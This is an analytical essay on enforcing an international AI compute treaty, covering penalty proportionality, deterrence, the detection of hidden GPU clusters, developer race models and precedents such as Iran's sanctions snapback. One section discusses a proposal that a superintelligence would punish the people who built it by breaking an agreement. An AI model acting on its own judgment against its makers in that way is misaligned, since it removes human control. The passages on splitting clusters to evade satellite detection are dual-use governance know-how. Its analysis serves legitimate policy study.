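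One argument for much harsher penalties is that superintelligence could kill everyone, and breaking a compute limit makes superintelligence more likely. Almost any penalty does less harm than human extinction, so by this argument almost any penalty is proportionate. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't go this far, because their draft requires even Protective Actions to be proportionate.

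The premise that superintelligence could kill everyone is credible, though its probability is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure. These are personal judgements, with no earlier superintelligences to check them against. But even a low probability would matter, since a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

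The premise that a breach makes extinction more likely is weaker, because it depends on the breach. Submitting a register late adds no measurable risk. A training run at twice the compute limit probably adds little risk directly, since larger models are already public. It could still lead other governments to abandon the limit, but a moderate penalty might prevent that if they can count on it being imposed.

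Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a harsh penalty should be compared with the next mildest one. Suppose a breach adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths. Stopping chip sales removes 90 per cent of the added risk, and a general embargo removes 95 per cent. The embargo saves 400 more lives on average than the chip stop, but in the earlier example an embargo killed about 900 children a year. If the breach instead added a one-in-10,000 chance, the embargo would save 40,000 more lives and might be justified. The argument can therefore work if the added risk is large enough, but nobody knows how large it is.

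Penalties can also cause catastrophes. If bombing a nuclear power's data centre had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected death toll would be one million.

In the Danube case before the International Court of Justice, Hungary similarly argued that it had to stop work on dams because they threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court replied that Hungary could have treated the river water or dumped gravel on the riverbed to stop it from sinking. Hungary had to consider treating the water even though that would have cost more. Likewise, a government that finds a hidden cluster can't claim that it has to use force if it could get the chips' operating licences withheld.

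The evidence of a breach may also be poor. Suppose 10 of the world's 1,000 large data centres host forbidden runs. Intelligence services identify 9 of them, but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. They would have about 59 suspects, about 50 of them innocent. Multiplying the deaths of 8 billion people by a 15 per cent chance of guilt still gives an enormous number, so the argument would support harsh action against all 59.

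Rivals could easily abuse the argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a promise. Any large enough training run might make superintelligence more likely, including a lawful run by a state that never joined the treaty. A government that wanted to hold back a rival could therefore cite the risk of extinction and choose whichever penalty would harm it most. The United Nations commentary warns that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially when one state is much stronger than the other.

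Supporters of harsh penalties reply that waiting for certainty may be fatal, because the evidence that a system is dangerous might appear only after it has escaped control, when no penalty can help. Scher and colleagues add that governments take strict precautions against risks, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. The International Court of Justice gave some support to early action when it said that a distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is certain and inevitable. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would not meet that standard.

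The reply is right about timing, but an interim freeze would let governments act early without a severe penalty. The nuclear comparison supports strict rules more than it supports harsh penalties, since regulators protect the public mainly through licences, design standards and inspections.

Severe penalties are easiest to justify when no milder options remain. If a state hid a training run far larger than any before it, refused to admit inspectors, and owned chips that no one else could switch off, other governments could reasonably impose broad sanctions on less evidence than they would otherwise need.

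### Taking more than the violator gained

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that companies and countries publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it. This penalty can be far larger than the matching test allows, because the gain from a successful breach may be much larger than any injury so far. Manheim wants the penalty to deter breaches because, if a superintelligence shared human values well enough to be useful, the first country to build one could gain so much that any treaty would be unstable.

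Manheim suggests that future AI systems would enforce the penalty. A superintelligence that shared human values would understand treachery, and might punish the people who built it by breaking an agreement, or refuse to reward them. If enough people endorsed this principle in advance, it would be hard to keep the principle out of the system's training data. A government planning to cheat would then have to worry that its own AI might turn against it. The agreement would need no new institution, and it could work without every country's support because even a government that refused to sign would have the same worry.

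Manheim accepts that companies and countries would still have to agree on the rules, and he expects the proposal to shift incentives only marginally. He also accepts that a superintelligence might not care about the agreement at all, but answers that building such a system would be even more foolish. He thinks a system that obeyed its makers but ignored everyone else's norms would be too untrustworthy for most of them to want.

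That last answer is doubtful. A government that breaks a treaty to get ahead of its rivals would probably prefer an obedient AI to a fair-minded one, and could try to train it to be obedient. The system might know about the agreement and still not want to enforce it. Even a benevolent superintelligence might see no point in punishing its makers, since it would already exist and the punishment could not undo the breach.

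The enforcement would also come too late. It begins only if a violator builds a superintelligence, so it would do nothing about the hidden cluster's much smaller model. The proposal requires the violator to lose more than it gained but sets no upper limit on the loss. A superintelligence might punish a whole population for its government's decision, or wrongly decide who had cheated, and no court could overrule it.

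Governments could adopt and enforce the principle themselves, but they would have to put a value on the state's gain. At $2 per chip per hour, the compute for the hidden cluster's run is worth about $2.8 million, while the state might value the finished model at $3 billion. A penalty slightly above $2.8 million would be trivial, and one above $3 billion could be far too harsh. Governments could avoid this calculation by making the state surrender both the model and the cluster. The state would then lose what it had gained, along with about $300 million of chips, provided that inspectors found every copy of the model.

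## When a penalty deters a breach

Making a violator surrender its model and chips would cancel the gain from a breach only if someone detected the breach. A government or company tempted to cheat will therefore consider its chance of escaping detection. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1974) built a general theory of law-breaking on this calculation. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

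### The basic condition

In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach if:

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the breach

A penalty deters a breach when the chance of having to pay it is greater than the gain from the breach divided by the penalty. Suppose a company faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion and expects to gain $0.5 billion by breaking a rule. The chance of paying the fine has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. At 30 per cent, the expected fine is $450 million, so the company gains $50 million on average by cheating. At 40 per cent, the expected fine is $600 million, so it loses $100 million on average.

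A one-third chance of a fine is hard to reach because a regulator has to detect the breach, prove it and then impose the fine. If it detects 60 per cent of breaches, proves 80 per cent of those and imposes the maximum in 70 per cent of the proven cases, the overall chance is just under 34 per cent. If it normally imposes only half the maximum, the chance of a fine has to exceed two thirds to deter a breach.

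Confiscating the gain as well as imposing the fine makes a breach easier to deter. Punishment then costs the company $2 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so any chance of punishment above 25 per cent is enough. False accusations weaken deterrence because a company that keeps the rules may be fined anyway. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being fined, it loses $150 million on average. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a company is to be fined if it breaks the rules, so with the fine alone, a guilty company's chance of being fined has to exceed about 43 per cent.

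### Delay

A fine that is due years later deters less, because the company can earn a return on the money in the meantime. If it earns 10 per cent a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in three years is equivalent to about $1.13 billion today, and the chance of punishment has to exceed 44 per cent to deter the breach. With a five-year delay, it has to exceed 54 per cent. Regulators could remove this advantage by charging interest from the date of the breach.

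Charging interest on a delayed penalty would not help deter a leader who expects to leave office before it arrives. A president who sees a 50% chance of leaving first might count only half the penalty, which would raise the chance of punishment needed to deter a breach from one third to two thirds.

The effect of delay is less clear for penalties other than fines. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin points out that someone facing a fine always benefits from delaying it, but someone facing another kind of punishment may reasonably want to get it over with. A state facing a ban on chip deliveries is unlikely to want that, because it can use the delay to stockpile chips.

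### A violator too strong to punish

The calculation so far assumes that other governments can still punish a state after its breach has succeeded. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI might be too powerful for anyone to punish. In that case, only the chance of detection before the breach succeeded would count toward deterrence.

Suppose other governments have a 20 per cent chance of catching a state before it finishes its project and, if they miss it, a 60 per cent chance of catching it afterwards. The chance of punishment is 68 per cent if they can punish the state at either time, but only 20 per cent if they can no longer punish it once the project succeeds.

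A state caught early also loses the prize, so the condition for deterrence becomes:

chance of early detection × penalty > chance of finishing × gain

With a 20 per cent chance of early detection and a gain of $0.5 billion, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. For a gain of $100 billion, it has to exceed $400 billion. If the penalty stays at $1.5 billion with that larger gain, the chance of early detection has to exceed 98.5 per cent. A government might value a decisive lead at far more than $100 billion, so threats alone probably can't deter one that expects to win it. Other governments would have to find the project early or physically prevent it from succeeding.

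The hidden cluster's model would be too small to give its owner such a lead, but the six-day run shows how little time inspectors may have to detect training early. If they have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the site each month, they have about a 1 per cent chance of discovering it during the run, but about a 71 per cent chance during the preparations if the state spends two years collecting chips and preparing the building. This is a strong reason to penalise hidden chips as well as forbidden training.

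### Certainty and severity

In the basic condition, a 10 per cent chance of losing $5 billion deters exactly as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. But Becker reported that experienced judges and lawyers generally believed that changing the chance of punishment has more effect on offenders than changing its size.

Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime and reached a more specific conclusion, that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of what follows. He relied on five studies of imprisonment in particular:

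- In a randomised trial, the threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.
- Under California's "three strikes" law, arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people whose trial for a second strike had ended in a lesser conviction.
- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
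- In Florida, there was no clear fall in offending when teenagers turned 18 and began to face adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult courts thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by about 5 percentage points, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns. A short sentence can deter, but adding years to a long one deters little more, and perhaps no more. Certainty of punishment isn't enough by itself, because the people in the fines trial were responding to a consequence they disliked. He also suggests that arrest deters partly because people can lose their job or their friends' respect, whatever the court decides.

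Other reviews agree, but they are not all independent. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishment is a strong deterrent. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research agency, draws on Nagin's earlier work. Tyler (2024) ranked the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

It would be a mistake to cite Nagin in defence of keeping AI fines low. All this evidence concerns individuals, many of them young and some acting on impulse. A company with a legal department is more likely to compare a fine with the gain from a breach. The finding about long sentences is also weak evidence about small fines. California's maximum penalty is trivial for a large developer, so a larger one could deter much more.

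Companies also seem to respond to the certainty of a penalty, provided that it costs them money. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of American pulp and paper mills by the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, estimated that one additional fine cut the rate of water pollution violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined themselves but had seen that the regulator was willing to fine others. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

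There is less evidence about governments, because few have faced comparable choices. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions laws of the late 1970s deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that still started them mostly had less to lose. If he is right, a credible threat can deter a government, but only one that needs what it would lose. The threat of losing access to foreign AI chips would therefore be much more likely to deter a state that imports all its chips than one that makes its own.

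### Finding the hidden cluster

Nobody can punish a breach that stays hidden, so the chance of detection limits how well any penalty can deter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
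|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Electricity records become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the local power company's help to see the records.

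The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if they were deliberately concealed.

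Searching for chips is more promising than searching for buildings, but the records have large gaps. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

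The hidden cluster needs only 1 per cent of that million. Its chips might belong to a known company, since knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is. About 17 million chips are outside the data centres Epoch AI has located.

The cluster is at the satellite limit, so the state could split it into two sites of 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of about that size could jointly carry out a large training run. Partly for this reason, they recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would still have to find the chips sold before tracking began.

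Several weak methods can together give a good chance of detection. Suppose satellites have a 30 per cent chance of finding the cluster, chip records 40 per cent and whistleblowers 20 per cent, and that these chances are independent. Together they have a 66 per cent chance. If punishment follows in 60 per cent of the cases detected, the overall chance of punishment is about 40 per cent, enough to deter the $0.5 billion breach in the earlier example. If the state evades the satellites by splitting the cluster, the chance of punishment falls to 31 per cent, which is not enough.

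### Races between developers

A developer's gain from cheating also depends on what its rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model of two teams racing to dominate an area of AI. In each round, each team works either safely or unsafely, and safe work is slower and costs more. The teams share a small income each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which the teams split if they tie. A team that works unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out its own winnings.

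In the main example, the prize is 10,000 units, a safe team needs 100 rounds to finish, and an unsafe team works 1.5 times as fast. Income is only 4 units a round, so the prize matters far more. The table gives a team's average prize per round.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Team works unsafely | 150 × chance of avoiding disaster | 75 × chance of avoiding disaster |

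Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above one third. At that risk, the unsafe payoff of 75 is multiplied by a two-thirds chance of avoiding disaster, which gives 50, the same as the safe payoff. But each team is tempted to work unsafely and take the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safe work is the better choice only if the risk is above about 78 per cent. If the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, both teams would gain from a rule that made them work safely, but neither has enough reason to do so without one.

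Ordinary monitoring barely helps in a short race. If a regulator catches a team and takes away one round's income, the team loses at most 4 units and can still win 10,000. Working safely until the rival cheats doesn't help either, because by then the rival has a head start. Both work better in a long race, where the prize is distant and the income from each round matters more. If a compute treaty relied on the threat that others would resume training, it would therefore be weakest when states thought the prize was close.

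Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added teams that work safely and punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. They might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Punishing a rival also slows the punishing team. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both teams, nobody wins the prize, and safe work prevails throughout the range between 33 and 78 per cent.

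Weaker punishment helps in only part of that range. Suppose the punisher cuts the unsafe team's speed by three quarters and loses the same amount of speed itself, which halts its own work. The unsafe team still wins, but it takes about 264 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. Under the paper's condition, the punisher's strategy then has the advantage when the risk is above about 56 per cent, rather than 78 per cent. Slowing a violator can therefore discourage cheating even if the violator still wins and the punisher loses as much speed as the violator does.

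Punishment can also suppress useful innovation. When it burdens the punisher little and badly damages the target, safe work spreads even where the risk of disaster is below one third. In the model, the teams as a group do better at that level of risk with fast, unsafe development. Rewarding safe teams by helping them work faster avoids this problem, but usually reduces unsafe work less when the risk is in the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when there is good evidence that it is high.

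*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only broken promises. If two teams agree to work safely and one cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it. A team that refuses to agree isn't punished. But teams that are willing to commit also work unsafely when they compete with a team that refused, so refusing doesn't give it an easy win over a careful rival.

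With this rule, teams that openly refuse to commit prevail at low risk, and innovation continues. At medium risk, committed teams that punish cheats prevail. At high risk, most teams work safely without an agreement. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) compared the approaches and found that punishing only broken commitments greatly reduced unsafe work at medium risk without suppressing innovation at low risk. If the punishment is inefficient, however, some teams make promises and break them.

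A treaty similarly binds only the states that join, but the model fits a compute treaty badly in two ways. Members would have to respond to a refusal by training unsafely themselves, which the treaty is meant to prevent. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the race, so a 30 per cent risk of disaster counts as acceptable because the teams lose only their winnings. Han and colleagues found similar results for short races when a disaster hurt the other teams too, but that still leaves out harm to the public. The case for tolerating unsafe work at low risk is reasonable for many products, but not for a system that might kill millions of people.

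The punishment models also assume that a team always sees whether its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, which is a strong assumption when clusters can be hidden. In the models, teams learn by copying others that do well, but governments may get only one chance at a race this important. The models are useful for showing how speed, risk and punishment interact, but their thresholds shouldn't be used to set real penalties.

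### What a government believes about AI

A government acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may differ greatly from other people's. Suppose a state would gain $3 billion from a forbidden system that worked but lose $30 billion if the system caused a catastrophe, and the penalty for breaking the treaty is $1.5 billion.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Expected gain from cheating | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
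|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3 billion | Even certain punishment is not enough |
| 5% | $1.35 billion | 90% |
| 7% | $690 million | 46% |
| 10% | –$300 million | None |

Small differences in belief can therefore matter more than large differences in the penalty. If the state expected a catastrophe to cost it $300 billion, a 1 per cent risk would be about enough to deter it without any penalty. Research that persuaded governments of a real danger would make a treaty easier to enforce, while research that made AI seem safer would make it harder, whether or not that research was correct.

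Fear of AI may not discourage a government from cheating if it believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. Suppose it thinks the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent if it keeps the treaty and 10 per cent if it cheats too. Cheating then adds only 2 percentage points to the risk, and the expected result is a gain of $2.1 billion instead of a loss of $300 million. Inspections can help by showing a worried government that its rivals are keeping to the limit.

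The party least worried about a forbidden model is also the most likely to cheat. If 20 states could each train one, a treaty would have to deter the government most confident, perhaps wrongly, that it could control the model, even if the average government feared the result.

### Why states keep their agreements

Some scholars think this approach gives penalties too much credit. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and recalculating the benefits of every obligation would take a lot of resources. When states fail to comply, the usual reasons are unclear rules, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change an economy. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they added that governments rarely agree to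 treaty sanctions, rarely use them and seldom get good results. They recommended transparency, help and discussion instead.

The ozone treaty supports much of this, since Russia ended CFC production after receiving aid and without losing any treaty rights. Another case, from arms control, began in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. There had been no embargo, but the United States had made correcting the breach a condition of a new arms treaty, so the Soviet government risked losing that treaty if it kept the radar.

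The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They thought compliance was high mainly because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise do. A deeper agreement can bring larger benefits, but it also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger penalties. Treaties with few penalties may have good compliance records because governments avoid signing demanding treaties they can't enforce.

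The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a demanding treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which lasted until the early 1990s. Clearer reporting forms or technical aid would not have stopped the programme, because neither unclear rules nor a shortage of scientists was the problem.

Each side is probably right about different duties in a compute treaty. The approach that Chayes and Chayes recommend should work for most late or mistaken reports. Downs and colleagues' argument is strongest for a strict limit on training, because leading AI powers would have to give up something they badly want. How much they would have to give up varies widely across the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, which set training ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

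A treaty's compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the treaty required countries to change. If no country had planned a training run above the treaty's compute ceiling, perfect compliance in the first year would show almost nothing about whether the penalties worked. Better evidence would be developers cancelling larger runs that they had planned before the treaty.

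## Who orders a penalty and whether it is carried out

After inspectors prove a breach, someone still has to order a penalty and governments have to carry it out. If either step fails, even good detection does little to deter breaches.

### Article XI and the hidden cluster

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any party can raise a concern about another party's compliance by notifying that state, the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the accuser can ask the Council to intervene. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a solution. The Council must find a breach before it can respond with measures such as extra monitoring or a call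 for sanctions.

The table applies these deadlines to the hidden cluster, assuming that another party gives notice 24 hours into the training run.

| Hours since the run began | Event | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Accuser gives notice | 17% |
| 60 | Acknowledgement is due | 43% |
| 70 | Run passes the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% |
| 140 | Run ends | 100% |
| 144 | Explanation is due | 100% |
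| No deadline | Council decides whether there was a breach | 100% |

The accused state could meet every deadline and still finish the run about four hours before its explanation was due. Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and they accept that even five days may be too long. The state also learns from the notice that someone has found its site. An accuser would do better to request a challenge inspection first, since the state then gets only a day's warning.

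### A Council of two

The Executive Council acts by consensus, and the draft doesn't stop a member from voting on its own case. The United States and China could therefore punish a smaller state whenever they agreed, but either could block a finding against itself or an ally.

Barring the accused member from voting would not solve the problem, because in a Council of two it would leave the accuser as the only judge. A larger Council could decide by a two-thirds vote without the accused. But Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so it could respond quickly, and neither power is likely to accept a treaty under which others could outvote it.

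Each power could still do a lot on its own. Each would run its own verification, and the technical body would have to give both powers all of its information unfiltered, so neither could suppress the evidence. Each could also stop chip sales, freeze assets or refuse visas under its own laws, and Article XII would let it go as far as using force.

The most useful power might be withholding approval. Inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored run, so either country could halt all of the other's new ones. This would do the refusing country little harm at first, though the other would probably do the same in return. Both would then lose useful medium-sized models, but neither would come any closer to superintelligence.

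### Referral to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's system of nuclear inspections, the agency's 35-member board can find a state in breach by majority vote. The board then reports the state to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

The IAEA board found Iran in breach in June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors had been investigating those sites since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The board then put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council on three occasions. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but they had no veto on the board.

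They do have one on the Security Council. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" for that reason.

The same procedure had led to sanctions 20 years earlier. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and that December the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on the country. At that time, Russia and China were willing to vote for them. A compute treaty that sent its hardest cases to the Security Council would also depend on relations among the great powers.

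### Suspending Syria's rights

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members impose a penalty that no single state can veto. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. In April 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply.

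In April 2021 the treaty's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Russia voted against but could not stop it, because the decision needed only two thirds of the votes cast for or against. Syria could no longer vote in the OPCW's governing bodies, stand for its executive council or hold office.

The penalty placed little burden on the states that imposed it, but it came four years after the attacks and took away little that Bashar al-Assad's government valued. The suspension was still in force when his government fell in December 2024. A compute treaty could use the same voting rule to suspend something more valuable, such as chip deliveries or approvals for monitored runs.

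The convention also has a stronger rule on challenge inspections than the MIRI draft, which borrowed the idea but requires the Council's consensus. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the rule is untested.

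### Iran and the snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran but let any participant in the deal start a 30-day countdown by reporting "significant non-performance". Unless the Council voted within that time to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return automatically, a process known as snapback. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes this as a reverse veto, because a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

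Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback countdown on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to UN Press. A later attempt to delay the snapback also failed, and the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September.

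Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions never returned. Their main argument is that the three European states skipped the deal's dispute procedure. According to Sedehi, the procedure allows 15 days for a joint commission, 15 for foreign ministers, 15 for an advisory board and five for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The European states had begun the procedure in 2020, but the commission never met. The European states had earlier made the same argument against Iran, when it reduced its compliance after the United States left the deal.

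The objectors also argue that the European states lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the trade and finance that Iran was promised. The International Court of Justice has generally been wary of such arguments. Resolution 2231 requires only a notice and a 30-day wait, so the European position looks stronger to me on the text. But the deal was annexed to the resolution, which gave the objectors a serious argument that the deal's steps had to come first.

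The dispute has badly weakened enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, including on its agenda, so Russia and China can stop it from listing new targets or examining violations. By September 2026 it had gone more than nine months without a chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate.

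Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, and governments can enforce them under their own laws. Western states might also set up a monitoring team outside the UN, an option that The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) describes. They did this for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel monitoring sanctions there in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but governments that reject the snapback will probably ignore it.

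A compute treaty could avoid some of these problems by stating whether an accuser must complete the dispute procedure before triggering a penalty, and whether a state accused of its own breach can still trigger one. The second question arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members rejected its notice as invalid, according to an Iranian letter quoted by Iran International. The treaty should also give its monitors a permanent mandate and budget, so that no one can stop their work by blocking a renewal.

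The Iranian timetable would be far too slow for AI. The dispute steps and the countdown could take 80 days in total, long enough for the hidden cluster to complete its run 13 times.

A reverse veto also makes false accusations more powerful. If the United States and China each had one, either could impose the treaty's penalties on the other at will. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring its inspectors to find a violation before the countdown begins, but both powers would then try to influence the choice of inspectors.

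### When states would rather not punish

Governments that have the votes and the evidence to punish a breach may still choose not to. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), a study of environmental treaties, the economist Scott Barrett argued that a threat is credible only if the punishing states are better off carrying it out than letting the breach pass. Otherwise they will be tempted to forgive the violator and renegotiate, and a violator that foresees this has little to fear.

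In its simplest form, a penalty meets this condition if:

harm it prevents > sales lost + damage from retaliation

Suppose the hiding state normally buys 10,000 chips a month. At the 2025 price, stopping sales for a year would cost the sellers about $3.75 billion in revenue, or about $1.9 billion in profit at a 50% margin. If another hidden run would do the exporting countries $10 billion of harm, stopping sales is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such a run by more than 19 percentage points. If the hiding state can also retaliate and do $3 billion of damage, the reduction has to exceed 49 points.

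Lost sales matter less when chips are scarce, because the manufacturer can sell the same chips to someone else. Retaliation may be the greater obstacle. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China responded in October with much tighter controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need and whose supply China dominates. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. A penalty for breaking a treaty could provoke the same response, although the American rule was not such a penalty.

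States are most tempted to renegotiate a penalty after a training run has finished. The violator might offer to admit inspectors if deliveries resume at once. Accepting would immediately give the other states sales and access for inspectors, while the main benefit of refusing would be to deter future violations, which may never be attempted. Setting a minimum length for the penalty in the treaty makes the offer easier to refuse, though the parties could still agree to waive that minimum.

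Barrett's condition favours penalties that also protect the states imposing them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett considered this threat credible because, without the restrictions, production could have moved to those countries and undone the members' efforts. Unlike a ban on buying the violator's textiles, cutting off its chip supply offers similar protection, because it keeps the violator from enlarging its cluster even if the penalty deters no one else.

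The costs also fall unevenly. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States would lose most of the sales, while every member would benefit. All members could pay into a fund to compensate the exporters, who would otherwise have good reason to oppose a long penalty.

### Sanctions on allies and adversaries

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are most willing to use sanctions where sanctions are least likely to work. A government that expects more conflict with a rival will accept some losses of its own if the rival loses more. But the rival also expects more conflict, so it resists for fear that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute. Allies worry less about this and concede more, but governments hesitate to sanction an ally unless they would lose little themselves.

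The two Koreas fit this pattern. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, after the United States threatened to withhold finance for a nuclear reactor and reconsider their wider relationship. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons programme through decades of American sanctions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence.

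If Drezner is right, an American threat to cut off chips would work best against a friendly country that had hidden a cluster, and might work in private before anyone imposed a penalty. But the United States would be tempted to overlook that breach or to block a finding in the Council. It would probably act quickly against China and get few concessions. A treaty could counter the favouritism towards allies by making the first measures automatic once inspectors had confirmed a breach. It would also need penalties for adversaries that limit the violator's computing power whether or not the violator gives in.

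### Making punishment cheaper

Several proposals make trade or other benefits depend on good conduct. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt and enforce agreed safety standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

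Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a country would have to enforce these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. This addresses Barrett's problem. A government that kept trading with a violator would risk its access to every certified market, so ignoring the breach could cost it more than joining in the penalty.

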